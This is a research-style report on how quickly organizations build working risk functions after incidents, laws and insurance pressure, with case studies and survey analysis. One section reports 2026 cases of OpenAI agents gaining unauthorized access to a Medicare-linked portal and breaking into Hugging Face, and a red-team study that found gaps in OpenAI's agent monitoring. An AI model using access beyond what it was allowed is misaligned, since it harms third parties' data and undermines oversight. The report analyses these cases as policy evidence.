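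CERT's job was to connect experts, affected users and government agencies during an emergency, and to collect reports of security flaws between emergencies. The announcement mentioned no power to make anyone fix a computer. Other agencies soon copied the idea. According to the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams*, the Department of Energy got a team for its more than 100,000 computers, and the Defense Communications Agency started a center for its own network. By 1990 there were enough teams to form an association, FIRST, which traces its origin to their poor coordination during a second worm in October 1989.

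The worm had a much less obvious effect on companies. Citicorp appointed the first known CISO only in 1995, after it suffered a theft. DARPA had argued that no single organization could be expected to maintain enough in-house expertise to handle such attacks alone. A shared center may therefore have replaced some internal functions that organizations would otherwise have built, so it shouldn't count as evidence that they were building them.

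The nuclear industry took longer to respond to its worst accident in the United States. On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nine months later, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at each other's plants. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the federal regulator already required every company to have safety programs and could fine those that broke its rules. INPO therefore mostly added an outside check on functions that companies were already supposed to have.

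The industry was acting partly under outside pressure. At a briefing for the NRC, the federal regulator, a speaker for INPO said the industry had learned that complying with regulations didn't guarantee safety. The speaker also cited the President's call on December 7, 1979, for the industry to set safety standards and monitor them. INPO started at about the same time, so the effect of the accident can't be separated from that of the political pressure.

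New nuclear companies don't necessarily feel the pressure that led to INPO's creation. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. Membership is voluntary, and they are deciding 47 years after the Three Mile Island accident.

### Incidents that led to nothing

People remember the worm and the reactor accident partly because new institutions followed, so a forecaster who uses only such cases will overestimate the effect of incidents. According to Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had essentially the same failure 18 months before Three Mile Island. The operators stopped it before it damaged the reactor, and the industry created no institute in response.

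The technical warning was similar in both cases, so the damage and the publicity probably explain the difference in response. This matters for forecasts about AI because a company may not act on a near miss, even if it contains all the information the company needs.

The best way to avoid this bias is to start with a list of incidents and check what followed each one. Researchers have done this for data breaches, which American companies often have to disclose by law.

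### Companies that suffer a breach

*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) uses online job advertisements to compare 1,435 American organizations that had suffered a breach with 87,628 that had not. It covers the six months before and after each organization's first breach in the data.

After a breach, the chance that an organization advertised at least one cybersecurity job in a given month rose by 2.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The increase was 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 points in the next three. Breached organizations also posted about 0.4 more cybersecurity jobs a month, roughly 12% above their average of 3.2.

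Security job advertisements at breached organizations rose by 31% between the two six-month periods, but their total job advertisements rose by 26%. Without a comparison group, most of the increase in security advertisements could easily be mistaken for an effect of the breach.

Breaches involving hacking or card fraud made organizations 3.6 percentage points more likely to advertise for security staff, while those involving lost laptops or paper files had no measurable effect. Overall, breached organizations were 2.1 points more likely to advertise for lawyers or public relations staff, the same increase as for security staff. When a breach attracted heavy press coverage and many online searches, organizations shifted toward hiring security staff.

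These figures don't show how many organizations appointed a security chief. The study's security category also includes database administrators and some other IT jobs, and an advertisement doesn't always lead to a hire. An organization that paid a supplier to improve its security wouldn't appear in the data. Citicorp took at least six months to appoint its security chief, so a six-month window could also miss many senior appointments.

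Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, followed organizations for longer. They matched 102 American organizations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. They then counted how many of five basic security functions, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, each organization's software or equipment covered.

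| Group | Functions covered in 2018 | Functions covered in 2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1.54 | 2.42 | 0.88 |
| Not attacked | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.42 |

The attacked organizations improved about twice as fast. Their extra increase of about 0.47 functions is statistically significant, but the twofold ratio is less reliable. The database changed how it classified products between 2018 and 2022, which may have raised or lowered the figures for both groups. Some organizations in the comparison group may also have had undisclosed attacks, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The database tracks products, and buying software is easier than building a team. Even two to three years after an attack, the average victim covered fewer than half of the five functions.

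### Companies that see others suffer one

A breach at one company could prompt others in its industry to act before they suffer one. Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, tested this with 1,592 large, medium and small listed American companies from 2008 to 2020. On average, 8% of the companies had a security chief in top management, defined as a vice president or higher.

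Companies were more likely to have a security chief at that level when more companies in their industry had suffered breaches. The effect was statistically significant but small for ordinary numbers of breaches. If one in 100 companies in an industry had a breach in a given quarter, Gao's estimate implies that the share with such a security chief would be about 0.3 percentage points higher. If one in ten did, the share would be 3.4 points higher.

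Gao also found weak evidence that companies copy each other, which is the assumption behind the logistic curve. When the share of an industry's companies with a senior security chief was 10 percentage points higher, a given company was about 1.9 percentage points more likely to have one, but the result was only borderline significant.

Neither result proves that one company's breach caused another's appointment. A new rule for hospitals, for example, could lead them both to disclose more breaches and to appoint more security chiefs. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, tried to address this by controlling for changes within each company that the data didn't record directly. Companies that hadn't suffered a breach were still more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management after a breach at a similar company. They also later had fewer serious weaknesses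 in their internal controls, which suggests that some of them did more than give someone a title.

### The OpenAI breaches of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. In July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The response to the Medicare breach is easier to date because the Australian parliament has published emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives most of the dates below.

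| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| By September 24 | The government launches an urgent review | 97 |
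| October 6 | OpenAI describes new safety measures to parliament | 109 |
| November 10 | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator | 144 |

More than half of the 144 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. The government then took two months to announce a regulator. A government can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about, so rules on reporting incidents may matter as much as the incidents themselves.

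Services Australia already had a CISO and a cybersecurity team, so it didn't have to create a security function. The team took about a day and a half to notice OpenAI's email, which had gone to an inbox for tips from the public. It confirmed the weakness five days after the email arrived and had already started work on a fix by then.

The planned regulator would enforce rules requiring companies that develop the most capable AI models to allow independent evaluation of those models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One was to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its AI model, according to Information Age's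 *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Such an offense would give companies a reason to put someone in charge of those steps and keep records of them, much as the American sentencing guidelines do.

An OpenAI bot's breach of a health database probably sped up Australia's existing plans for AI regulation. The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) reports that the government was already pushing for strict rules. The legislation is due in 2027, and the AI Safety Institute that would test the models existed before the breach. CERT and INPO were operating within weeks or months of the incidents that led to them, whereas Australia had only a plan after almost five months. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to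 test the models.

Australian organizations can take the first step without waiting for the law. *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, official guidance for government bodies and large companies, advises them to immediately appoint a named executive accountable for both attacks that use AI and the organization's own use of it. This advice may not be a response to the Medicare breach, and following it would complete only the first stage of building a risk function.

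Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told parliament that the company would now report security incidents immediately and was introducing a system for immediate intervention if its agents proved capable of unauthorized actions (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The intervention system comes close to the fourth stage, authority to stop, but it leaves open who at OpenAI can order an intervention.

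In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), by the evaluator METR, reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents. It found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, when the tests began. By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring all such training for its most capable models, as it reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The change came about three months after the Hugging Face breach, but METR's tests may have contributed as much as the breach did.

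Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the number of incidents the company had disclosed at 19 by October 16. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger financial reason to build risk functions, but the case could take years.

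### How an insurer can change a company

An insurer can influence a company before anything goes wrong. It usually starts with a questionnaire, in which it may ask who is responsible for security. That question alone can lead a company to notice that nobody is. The insurer then uses the answers to decide whether to offer cover and at what price.

An insurance discount rarely covers the salary of a new executive. If a company pays $100,000 a year for cyber insurance and having a security chief would reduce this by 10%, it would save $10,000, a small fraction of the salary. A condition of cover is a stronger incentive, because a company that doesn't meet it can't buy the policy, or may not get paid after a loss. But a company can meet a condition only on paper, so the insurer may need to send an inspector or test the company's systems.

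Insurers can also exclude a risk from the policy. The company then bears any losses itself, which may lead it to manage the risk better, but the insurer no longer has a financial reason to check whether it does.

### Boiler insurance

Steam boilers are the classic example of insurers making a technology safer. In April 1865, boilers exploded on the *Sultana*, a Mississippi River steamboat, killing more than 1,100 people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company was chartered the following year. Its founders had been discussing boiler explosions since 1857 and drew on an English model, so the disaster sped up an idea they were already considering.

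The company combined insurance with regular inspections by engineers, who could find corroded plates or faulty safety valves before a boiler exploded. An owner who refused to make repairs risked losing cover. This gave factories an outside check on their boilers when many states had no inspection law.

Voluntary insurance still left many people unprotected. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. Explosions later became much rarer, but insurers weren't the only cause, because the new rules and better materials arrived over the same period.

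Organizations can take insurers' inspections more seriously than a regulator's. Devanney recounts talking to the manager of a university research reactor, who worried far more about insurance inspectors than about federal ones. The manager would leave a harmless error in the paperwork for the federal inspector to find, so that both sides could show they had done their jobs. This is one anecdote from a critic of the regulator, but it illustrates why an inspection is useful only if the inspector cares about the result.

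### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have a harder task than boiler insurers because hackers, unlike corrosion, adapt and look for whatever a company has failed to protect. An attack on one widely used piece of software can also hit thousands of policyholders at once.

*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. The insurers' questionnaires covered security practices, but only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted their prices for particular security measures. Others charged a flat rate or based the price mainly on a company's size and industry, so appointing a security chief would not have lowered the premium they charged.

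MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021), in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, concluded that insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped. One reason is that an insurer that demands expensive changes can lose the customer to a rival that asks for less.

Insurers became stricter after a wave of ransomware attacks. According to the insurance broker Marsh, American cyber insurance prices rose by 130% in the year to the last quarter of 2021. Many insurers began to insist on multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity in addition to a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication on its application. Within two months, the two sides agreed to cancel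 the policy.

This shows that insurers can enforce a requirement, though in this case the insurer checked only after the attack. The stricter rules mostly concerned technical measures that an IT department can install, so they provide little evidence that insurers made companies appoint a security chief or give one more authority.

Hajizada and colleagues counted how many of four core types of security product each organization had, including firewalls and tools that control who can log in. Their counts allow a rough check on how widely pressure from insurers had an effect. Among organizations that hadn't suffered an attack, the average went from 1.41 in 2018 to 1.37 in 2022, even though insurers had become stricter. The change in how the database classified products could be hiding an increase, and the study doesn't separate insured organizations from uninsured ones, but the figures show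 no large general improvement.

### Insurance for AI

Insurers are responding to AI in two opposite ways. Some are excluding it from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover claims against a company by people outside it. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

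An exclusion affects a company only if its insurer chooses to add it, usually at renewal. Even then, a company that doesn't expect a claim may accept the gap in coverage. Exclusions are therefore a weak reason to expect companies to appoint AI risk officers quickly.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced a similar product with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Both require the system to be assessed before the insurer agrees to cover it. The assessment resembles a boiler inspection, but it tests the product and doesn't necessarily examine who manages the risk.

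The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, links insurance for AI agents to AIUC-1, a standard that combines technical tests with an audit of the company seeking cover. The standard also addresses accountability, including who approves changes to an AI system. If customers started to demand this kind of insurance from their suppliers, that demand could push suppliers through several stages of building an internal function at once: naming someone responsible, writing a mandate and accepting an independent check. The market is too new to show whether it will have this effect.

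### Adding incidents and insurers to a forecast

The evidence supports only rough adjustments to the hazard rate. None of the studies or cases above measured this rate directly, so the multipliers below are judgments based on them.

| Driver | Multiplier | How long to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident at the organization itself | 1 to 2 | Two to three years |
| An incident at another company in the industry | 1 to 1.1 | Up to a year |
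| An insurer's questionnaire, price or exclusion | About 1 | As long as the policy lasts |
| A condition of cover that the insurer checks | 1 to 2 | As long as the company needs the cover |

Even the largest of these effects adds little to the overall speed if few organizations experience it. Suppose that each year 5% of organizations without a risk function would normally create one, and 10% of those without one have a serious incident that doubles their rate for two years. At any time, about a fifth of the organizations would have the doubled rate, which raises the average from 5% to about 6%. Half of the organizations would then have the function after about 11 years, compared with 13 to 14 without any incidents and just over four under a law that tripled the rate.

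An incident can therefore have its largest effect by making a law take effect sooner. If the same law took effect two years earlier, about 28% of the organizations would have created the function by the end of those two years, compared with about 10% otherwise. Forecasters should estimate the chance of such a law separately from the incident's other effects, so that they don't count the law's effect twice.

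## Telling a working function from a title

American banks that had to add a chief risk officer under the 2010 law did not become safer as a result. Banks whose risk officers had high rank and pay, and the backing of an active board committee, did somewhat better on their worst days. A forecaster who counts titles will therefore overestimate how quickly organizations build working functions, and ignoring functions that are later dissolved will make the overestimate larger.

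### Why organizations adopt structures they don't use

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt many of their offices, policies and job titles because courts, regulators, professions and the public regard them as the proper way to run things. Sociologists had previously explained these structures mainly as ways to coordinate work. Having them makes it easier to raise money and to answer a charge of negligence, whether or not they improve the work. For example, a no-smoking sign helps protect a company from blame even if nobody enforces it, and an economic analysis can reassure investors even if nobody has read it.

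Such structures can get in the way of the work, but a company that refused to adopt them or admitted that they don't fit would lose trust. So companies often keep the structure on paper while daily decisions go on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers keep the goals vague, leave the details to professionals and avoid collecting data on results. Outsiders often go along with this. Accreditors and boards of trustees, for example, tend to accept credentials at face value.

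Decoupling isn't necessarily dishonest. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff often sincerely try to make things work behind the scenes. They expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to evaluate. This is true of most risk functions, because they succeed when accidents don't happen.

Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, studied how one such structure spread. After the American civil rights laws of the 1960s, many employers created formal procedures for nonunion employees to appeal managers' decisions, though no law required them to. Edelman's team interviewed personnel directors at 52 organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area, chosen from the phone book, and recorded when each had created its first procedure.

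| Period | Organizations creating their first procedure | Approximate hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1964 Civil Rights Act | 9 | – |
| The following decade | 7 | 2% |
| 1975 to 1983 | 16 | 7% |

Another two organizations had a procedure but couldn't date it. The share of organizations with a procedure rose from about 19% in 1964 to 65% in 1983, which implies that going from 10% to 90% would take about 40 years. Large organizations, those close to government and those with specialized personnel offices adopted procedures faster. By 1980 a court had treated having a procedure as evidence that an employer was fair, which gave employers a reason to have one even if nobody used it.

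Several personnel directors volunteered that employees rarely used the structure. Edelman didn't measure use systematically, and suggested that employees may have avoided it because they feared retaliation or expected to lose. The study is good evidence that a law can spread a structure it doesn't require, but weak evidence that the structure was hollow.

### Do risk officers reduce risk?

At the start of the financial crisis, American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* noted that chief risk officers were gaining prominence just as the industry seemed to have suffered a widespread failure of risk management. Researchers have since tested whether the officers helped and have reached different conclusions.

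The most damaging result comes from *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), which examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a loan. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, including credit derivatives, but no more likely to use traditional ones such as futures.

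Pernell and colleagues proposed two explanations for the increase in derivatives trading. The first is that risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and responded by presenting themselves as able to increase profits for a given amount of risk, a goal that complex derivatives suited. The second is that other managers may have become less careful because the bank now had somebody in charge of risk. It is also possible that banks appointed a CRO because they already planned to trade more derivatives, in which case the officer didn't cause the increase.

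Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a more favorable conclusion by measuring strength instead of presence. For 72 large listed American bank holding companies, they combined six facts into an index:

- whether the bank had a CRO or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
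- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They compared the index with each bank's "tail risk", the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. In a comparison across banks, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the next year. For an average bank, this means a fall of about 4.4% on a very bad day instead of 4.7%. In a comparison of each bank with itself over time, tail risk was 13.2% lower, which means a fall of about 4.1%. Banks with stronger functions before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

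A bank that becomes more cautious may strengthen its risk function and cut its risks at the same time, without one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli thought this was very difficult to rule out, although further tests suggested it didn't explain the whole result. They also found that the banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis didn't go on to strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did. Some banks may have a lasting appetite for risk that affects both their losses and their controls.

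Balasubramanyan and colleagues could isolate cause better because the 2010 law forced some banks to add a CRO or a board risk committee. Using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, they compared those banks with banks that already had one. They also compared banks just above the law's size thresholds with banks just below. Neither comparison showed that the additions reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence that a CRO increased it. Risk did fall after the law passed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed the drop to the new officers.

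Outside banking, the evidence is more encouraging. *The impact of chief risk officer appointments on firm risk* (2022) followed 435 listed American companies from 2006 to 2016 and found that appointing a chief risk officer reduced risk and made operations more efficient. Efficiency improved more where the officer had more power. But companies chose when to appoint the officer, so other changes they made at the time could explain part of the improvement.

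### Reconciling the studies

The studies measured different things, so most of their results can be true together.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pernell and colleagues | Presence of a CRO, and use of derivatives | More of the riskiest derivatives |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Strength of the function, and share price falls on the worst days | Smaller falls |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Adding a CRO or committee because of a law, and swings in the share price | No reduction |
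| The 2022 study of 435 companies | Appointing a CRO, and company risk | Lower risk |

Holding more derivatives doesn't always increase a bank's losses on its worst days. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives had slightly lower tail risk, all else equal, though the difference was too small to matter. A bank with a powerful chief risk officer could therefore have held more derivatives and still lost less on bad days.

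The difference between the presence of a chief risk officer (CRO) and the strength of the role explains more. By Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, the share of banks with a CRO rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008. The share with a CRO among the five highest-paid executives rose from 11.1% in 1994 to only 43.5% in 2009, which implies that going from 10% to 90% would take about 36 years. A bank that appointed a CRO only to satisfy the law would count in full in a study of presence but score low on an index of strength. Balasubramanyan and colleagues similarly concluded that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having a CRO.

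Other research on banks fits this pattern, with results that concern what people did or had the authority to do more than what their titles were. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid in which banks whose CRO reported to the board had better share returns during the crisis, but having a risk committee made no difference. They also cite Hines and Peters, who concluded that the risk committees financial institutions formed voluntarily were largely symbolic. *Risk governance*, a study of American bank holding companies, linked lower tail risk and better performance to boards that set out how much risk the bank should accept.

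The study of the 2010 law didn't test strong functions, and because few banks still had to comply, it could have missed an effect as small as 5%. Appointing someone seems to have little reliable effect, while a strong function probably reduces risk modestly. If the effect grew in proportion to strength, even a function two standard deviations stronger would reduce tail risk by only about 11% to 26%. A forecast that assumes a working function halves the harm is therefore optimistic, at least for banks.

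Pernell and colleagues' explanation also gives reason to worry about the officer's goals. A chief AI officer whose bonus depends on getting staff to use AI has much the same conflict as a risk manager who promises higher profits.

### A checklist for each stage

The checklist below is based on records of past events, because a company can write a policy in a day but can't easily fake three years of spending or a delayed launch.

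| Stage | What to ask for | A good answer | A hollow answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is named | The person's calendar, other duties and bonus terms | Most of the week goes to this risk, and the bonus doesn't depend on sales or launches | The head of IT has an extra title |
| A mandate is written | The document, and a decision that it changed | It lists the systems it covers, the limits, and who decides when a system exceeds one | It promises "responsible use" and sets no limits |
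| Staff and budget follow | Headcount and spending for the past three years | Both have kept up with the company's use of the technology | The company has promised money, or borrows volunteers from other teams |
| Authority to stop or escalate is granted | Launches that the function delayed or changed, and disputes it took to the board | There are dated cases, including one that cost the company money | The right exists, but nobody can describe how to use it |
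| The function is independently checked | The latest audit report, and what happened to its findings | The auditor chose what to test, and the company fixed the problems by a set date | The auditor read the policies and issued a certificate |

The French data protection officers show how much the third row can matter, since most had no team and most had no budget.

The fourth row is the hardest to judge. A function that has never stopped anything may be powerless, or its company may have launched nothing dangerous. The forecaster can ask for evidence of a rehearsal, such as one in which staff raised a false alarm and timed how long it took to reach somebody who could halt the system. A company may have good reasons to keep security findings confidential, but it could still show them to an auditor, so refusing everyone access is a bad sign.

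It is reasonable to count a function as working only if the company has good answers in the first four rows. Two people should score each company separately, because telling a good answer from a hollow one is partly a matter of judgment. If they often disagree, the count isn't reliable enough to estimate how quickly companies build these functions.

### A trial with simulated staff

*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) offers a way to try out the checklist, although no real employees took part. GPT-5.5, an AI model, played four people at a lender: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the owner of an AI system. The model had to apply the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, to a problem at work.

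One of the two AI systems scored the risk of each loan, and the other was an assistant that helped staff assess applications. The three problems were a poorly justified decision against a borrower, signs that the lender treated a protected group worse, and staff who had gradually come to rely too much on the system. With four roles and five answers for each combination, there were 120 answers, which a language model scored against fixed criteria.

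All 120 answers got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into tasks and saying who was responsible for what. A checklist that covered only named people and written duties would have passed them all. The answers differed on whether a warning would reach somebody who could act on it and whether a correction would come back, which the fourth row of the checklist covers. All 30 answers from the top executive did well on this, compared with 19 from the line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the system owner.

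The exercise's design explains part of the gap between the roles, since the prompts gave executives authority and the scoring rewarded answers that used it. Simons and Broniatowski warn that simulated staff probably know more than real ones about who decides what in their organization. The numbers therefore can't be used to estimate how many real companies have a hollow function.

The exercise exposed a gap in the checklist. Only 22 of the 120 answers plausibly reduced risk, 17 of them for the scoring system and 5 for the assistant. A scoring system has thresholds and error rates that a risk team can adjust. With the assistant, much of the danger lay in how staff used its advice. In 19 other answers, the work on the assistant was useful to the organization but didn't reduce risk, and the framework didn't fully fit how people used the tool.

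The second row therefore needs another question: can the function see and change how staff use the system? A good answer would include a sample of cases in which staff accepted bad advice from the system, and a change made to their work as a result. Test results for the model alone would not answer the question. No one yet knows whether the improved checklist works. To test it properly, researchers would need to score real companies now and check whether those with good answers later have fewer or smaller incidents.

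### Functions that disappear

Organizations sometimes drop a post after adopting it, though adoption curves usually assume that they keep what they adopt. The recruiting firm Crist Kolder Associates found that the share of large American companies with a chief operating officer, who runs a company's daily business, fell from 48% in 2000 to 35% in 2013. The share had recovered to about 40% by 2022. Companies that dropped the post still needed someone to run daily operations, so the decline doesn't mean that they stopped doing the work.

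Technology companies have dissolved several AI ethics and safety teams. The dates below come from company statements and press reports.

| Team | Created | Dissolved | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | By early 2021 | November 2022 | No announced replacement |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | By 2020 | March 2023 | A separate Office of Responsible AI continued |
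| Meta, Responsible AI | 2019 | November 2023 | Most staff moved to generative AI |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Other teams took over the research |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | September 2024 | February 2026 | Staff moved to other teams |

The checklist's questions about staff and budget would have revealed problems at two of these teams while they still existed. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had cut its team from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven in October 2022, five months before dissolving it. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to Superalignment, its team researching how to control AI systems smarter than people, but Fortune later reported that the team never received it.

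Dissolving a team doesn't always mean losing the function. Microsoft kept its central office, so a yearly count of companies with an AI risk function might not have changed. Superalignment was a research team and didn't decide whether OpenAI could release a model. Eleven days after news that the team had been dissolved, OpenAI announced a board safety committee, which initially included the chief executive. In September 2024 the committee became independent of management and gained the power to delay a release. OpenAI lost a group of researchers and gained a committee with some formal authority, and neither can replace the other.

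These cases can't show how often AI risk teams close, because closures attract news coverage that surviving teams don't get. Measuring the closure rate would require a list of all the AI risk teams that existed in, say, 2022 and a count of how many still exist.

### Correcting the speed

Repeated surveys capture closures, since a company that has dropped its function no longer counts as having one. The basic hazard model misses them because it tracks each company only until that company creates the function. Press searches that record only a company's first appointment also miss closures.

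The fix is to estimate a second rate, the chance that an organization with the function drops it in the next year. The number of chief operating officer posts fell by about 2.4% a year, net of new posts, so the closure rate was higher. Suppose that each year 5% of organizations without an AI risk function create one and 2.4% of those with one drop it. Half of all organizations would then have the function after 17 to 18 years, compared with 13 to 14 if none dropped it, and the share would level off at about 68%.

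Closures matter less under a binding law. If the law triples the creation rate to 15%, the same rate of closures delays the halfway point by only about three months. In practice the delay would probably be shorter, because a firm that must have a security chief can't legally abolish the post.

Hollow functions lower the measured speed most when they become more common over time. In the earlier invented example, 10% of insurers have an AI risk officer in 2022 and 30% have one in 2026.

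| Hollow functions in 2022 | Hollow functions in 2026 | Insurers with a working function | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10%, then 30% | about 13 years |
| Half | Half | 5%, then 15% | about 15 years |
| One in five | Half | 8%, then 15% | about 25 years |

The last row is a realistic possibility because late adopters are more likely to be copying others than meeting a need of their own. Tolbert and Zucker found signs of this in American cities, where a city's characteristics predicted early adoption of civil service rules much better than late adoption.

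Some functions that exist only in title later become working ones. Financial institutions often started company-wide risk programs years after they appointed chief risk officers, so a function that fails the checklist in 2026 may pass it later. A forecaster should score the same organizations again every few years and measure separately how quickly they create titles and how quickly they build working functions.

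## Testing the claim that companies are adopting AI roles faster than before

According to IBM's press release *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (May 2026), 76% of organizations had a chief AI officer in 2026, up from 26% in 2025. At that pace, the share would rise from 10% to 90% in about 2 years. The same rise took about 20 years for chief risk officers in large financial institutions, and is taking about 30 for security chiefs in large American companies.

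But IBM's two figures come from different surveys of different people, which probably explains most of the jump. Other counts suggest that the title will take roughly 10 years to spread through large companies, which is still fast. There is much less evidence on how quickly companies are building functions that manage AI's risks.

### IBM's two surveys

The 76% comes from *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), a report on a survey of chief executives by the IBM Institute for Business Value, IBM's research arm. According to a footnote, the 26% comes from the institute's *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), a study of chief AI officers.

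| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January to March 2025 | February to April 2026 |
| Respondents | 624 chief AI officers or equivalents, found by contacting over 2,300 organizations | 2,000 chief executives or equivalents |
| Countries or territories | 22 | 33 |
| Company size | Not given | Median revenue of $5.8 billion; nearly four in five listed |
| Whose job counted | Officers for the whole company, one business unit or one region could take part | Not given |
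| Share with a chief AI officer | 26% | 76% |

Neither report gives the exact question behind its figure. *Rewiring the C-suite* uses the study of AI officers for comparison, though IBM's 2025 survey of chief executives would have been a fairer choice.

The 26% may be too low. IBM's 624 respondents are 26% of the 2,400 organizations contacted, so the figure may be the share of organizations whose chief AI officer responded. A company whose chief AI officer ignored the invitation would then count as not having one. IBM says that 26% of the organizations reported having the post. If so, nearly all of those officers must have agreed to take part, which would be unusual.

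One difference between the surveys can't explain the jump, because it would have raised the 2025 starting figure. IBM ran the 2025 study with the Dubai Future Foundation, and the United Arab Emirates was among the best-represented countries. Its government has placed chief AI officers across its departments.

### The speed that IBM's figures imply

IBM's 2025 report also gives a share of 11% for 2023. That figure comes from a November 2023 article in *CIO* magazine, so it isn't from an IBM survey either. The three figures therefore come from three sources, but the log-odds method still shows how far the last one departs from the other two.

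| Period | Change in share | Rise in log-odds per year | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | 11% to 26% | 0.52 | about 8 years |
| 2025 to 2026 | 26% to 76% | 2.20 | 2 years |

If the earlier trend had continued, 37% of organizations would have had a chief AI officer in 2026. The 2023 and 2025 figures may be only 18 months apart, in which case the 10-to-90 time was about 6 years and the forecast for spring 2026 rises to about 43%. Sampling error can't explain the rest of the gap between the forecast and the actual share, because samples of 2,000 have a margin of error of only about two percentage points.

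### Could it be real?

A rise from 26% to 76% in one year would require 68% of the organizations without a chief AI officer to appoint one. The fastest voluntary rate in Deloitte's figures for chief risk officers was 26% a year. No law required companies in general to appoint a chief AI officer in 2025, and even when American states required their cities to adopt civil service rules, somewhere over a third complied in the first year.

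Adoption may well have sped up in 2025, as companies moved from trying out chatbots to relying on AI agents. But even if the log-odds had grown twice as fast as before, the share would have reached only 50% in 2026, leaving about half of the 50-point increase unexplained.

IBM's 76% figure also can't apply to organizations in general. The US Census Bureau found that only 37% of American businesses with at least 250 employees used AI in the months around IBM's survey, and few companies appoint an executive for a technology they don't use. At most, the figure applies to companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

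### Surveys from the same year

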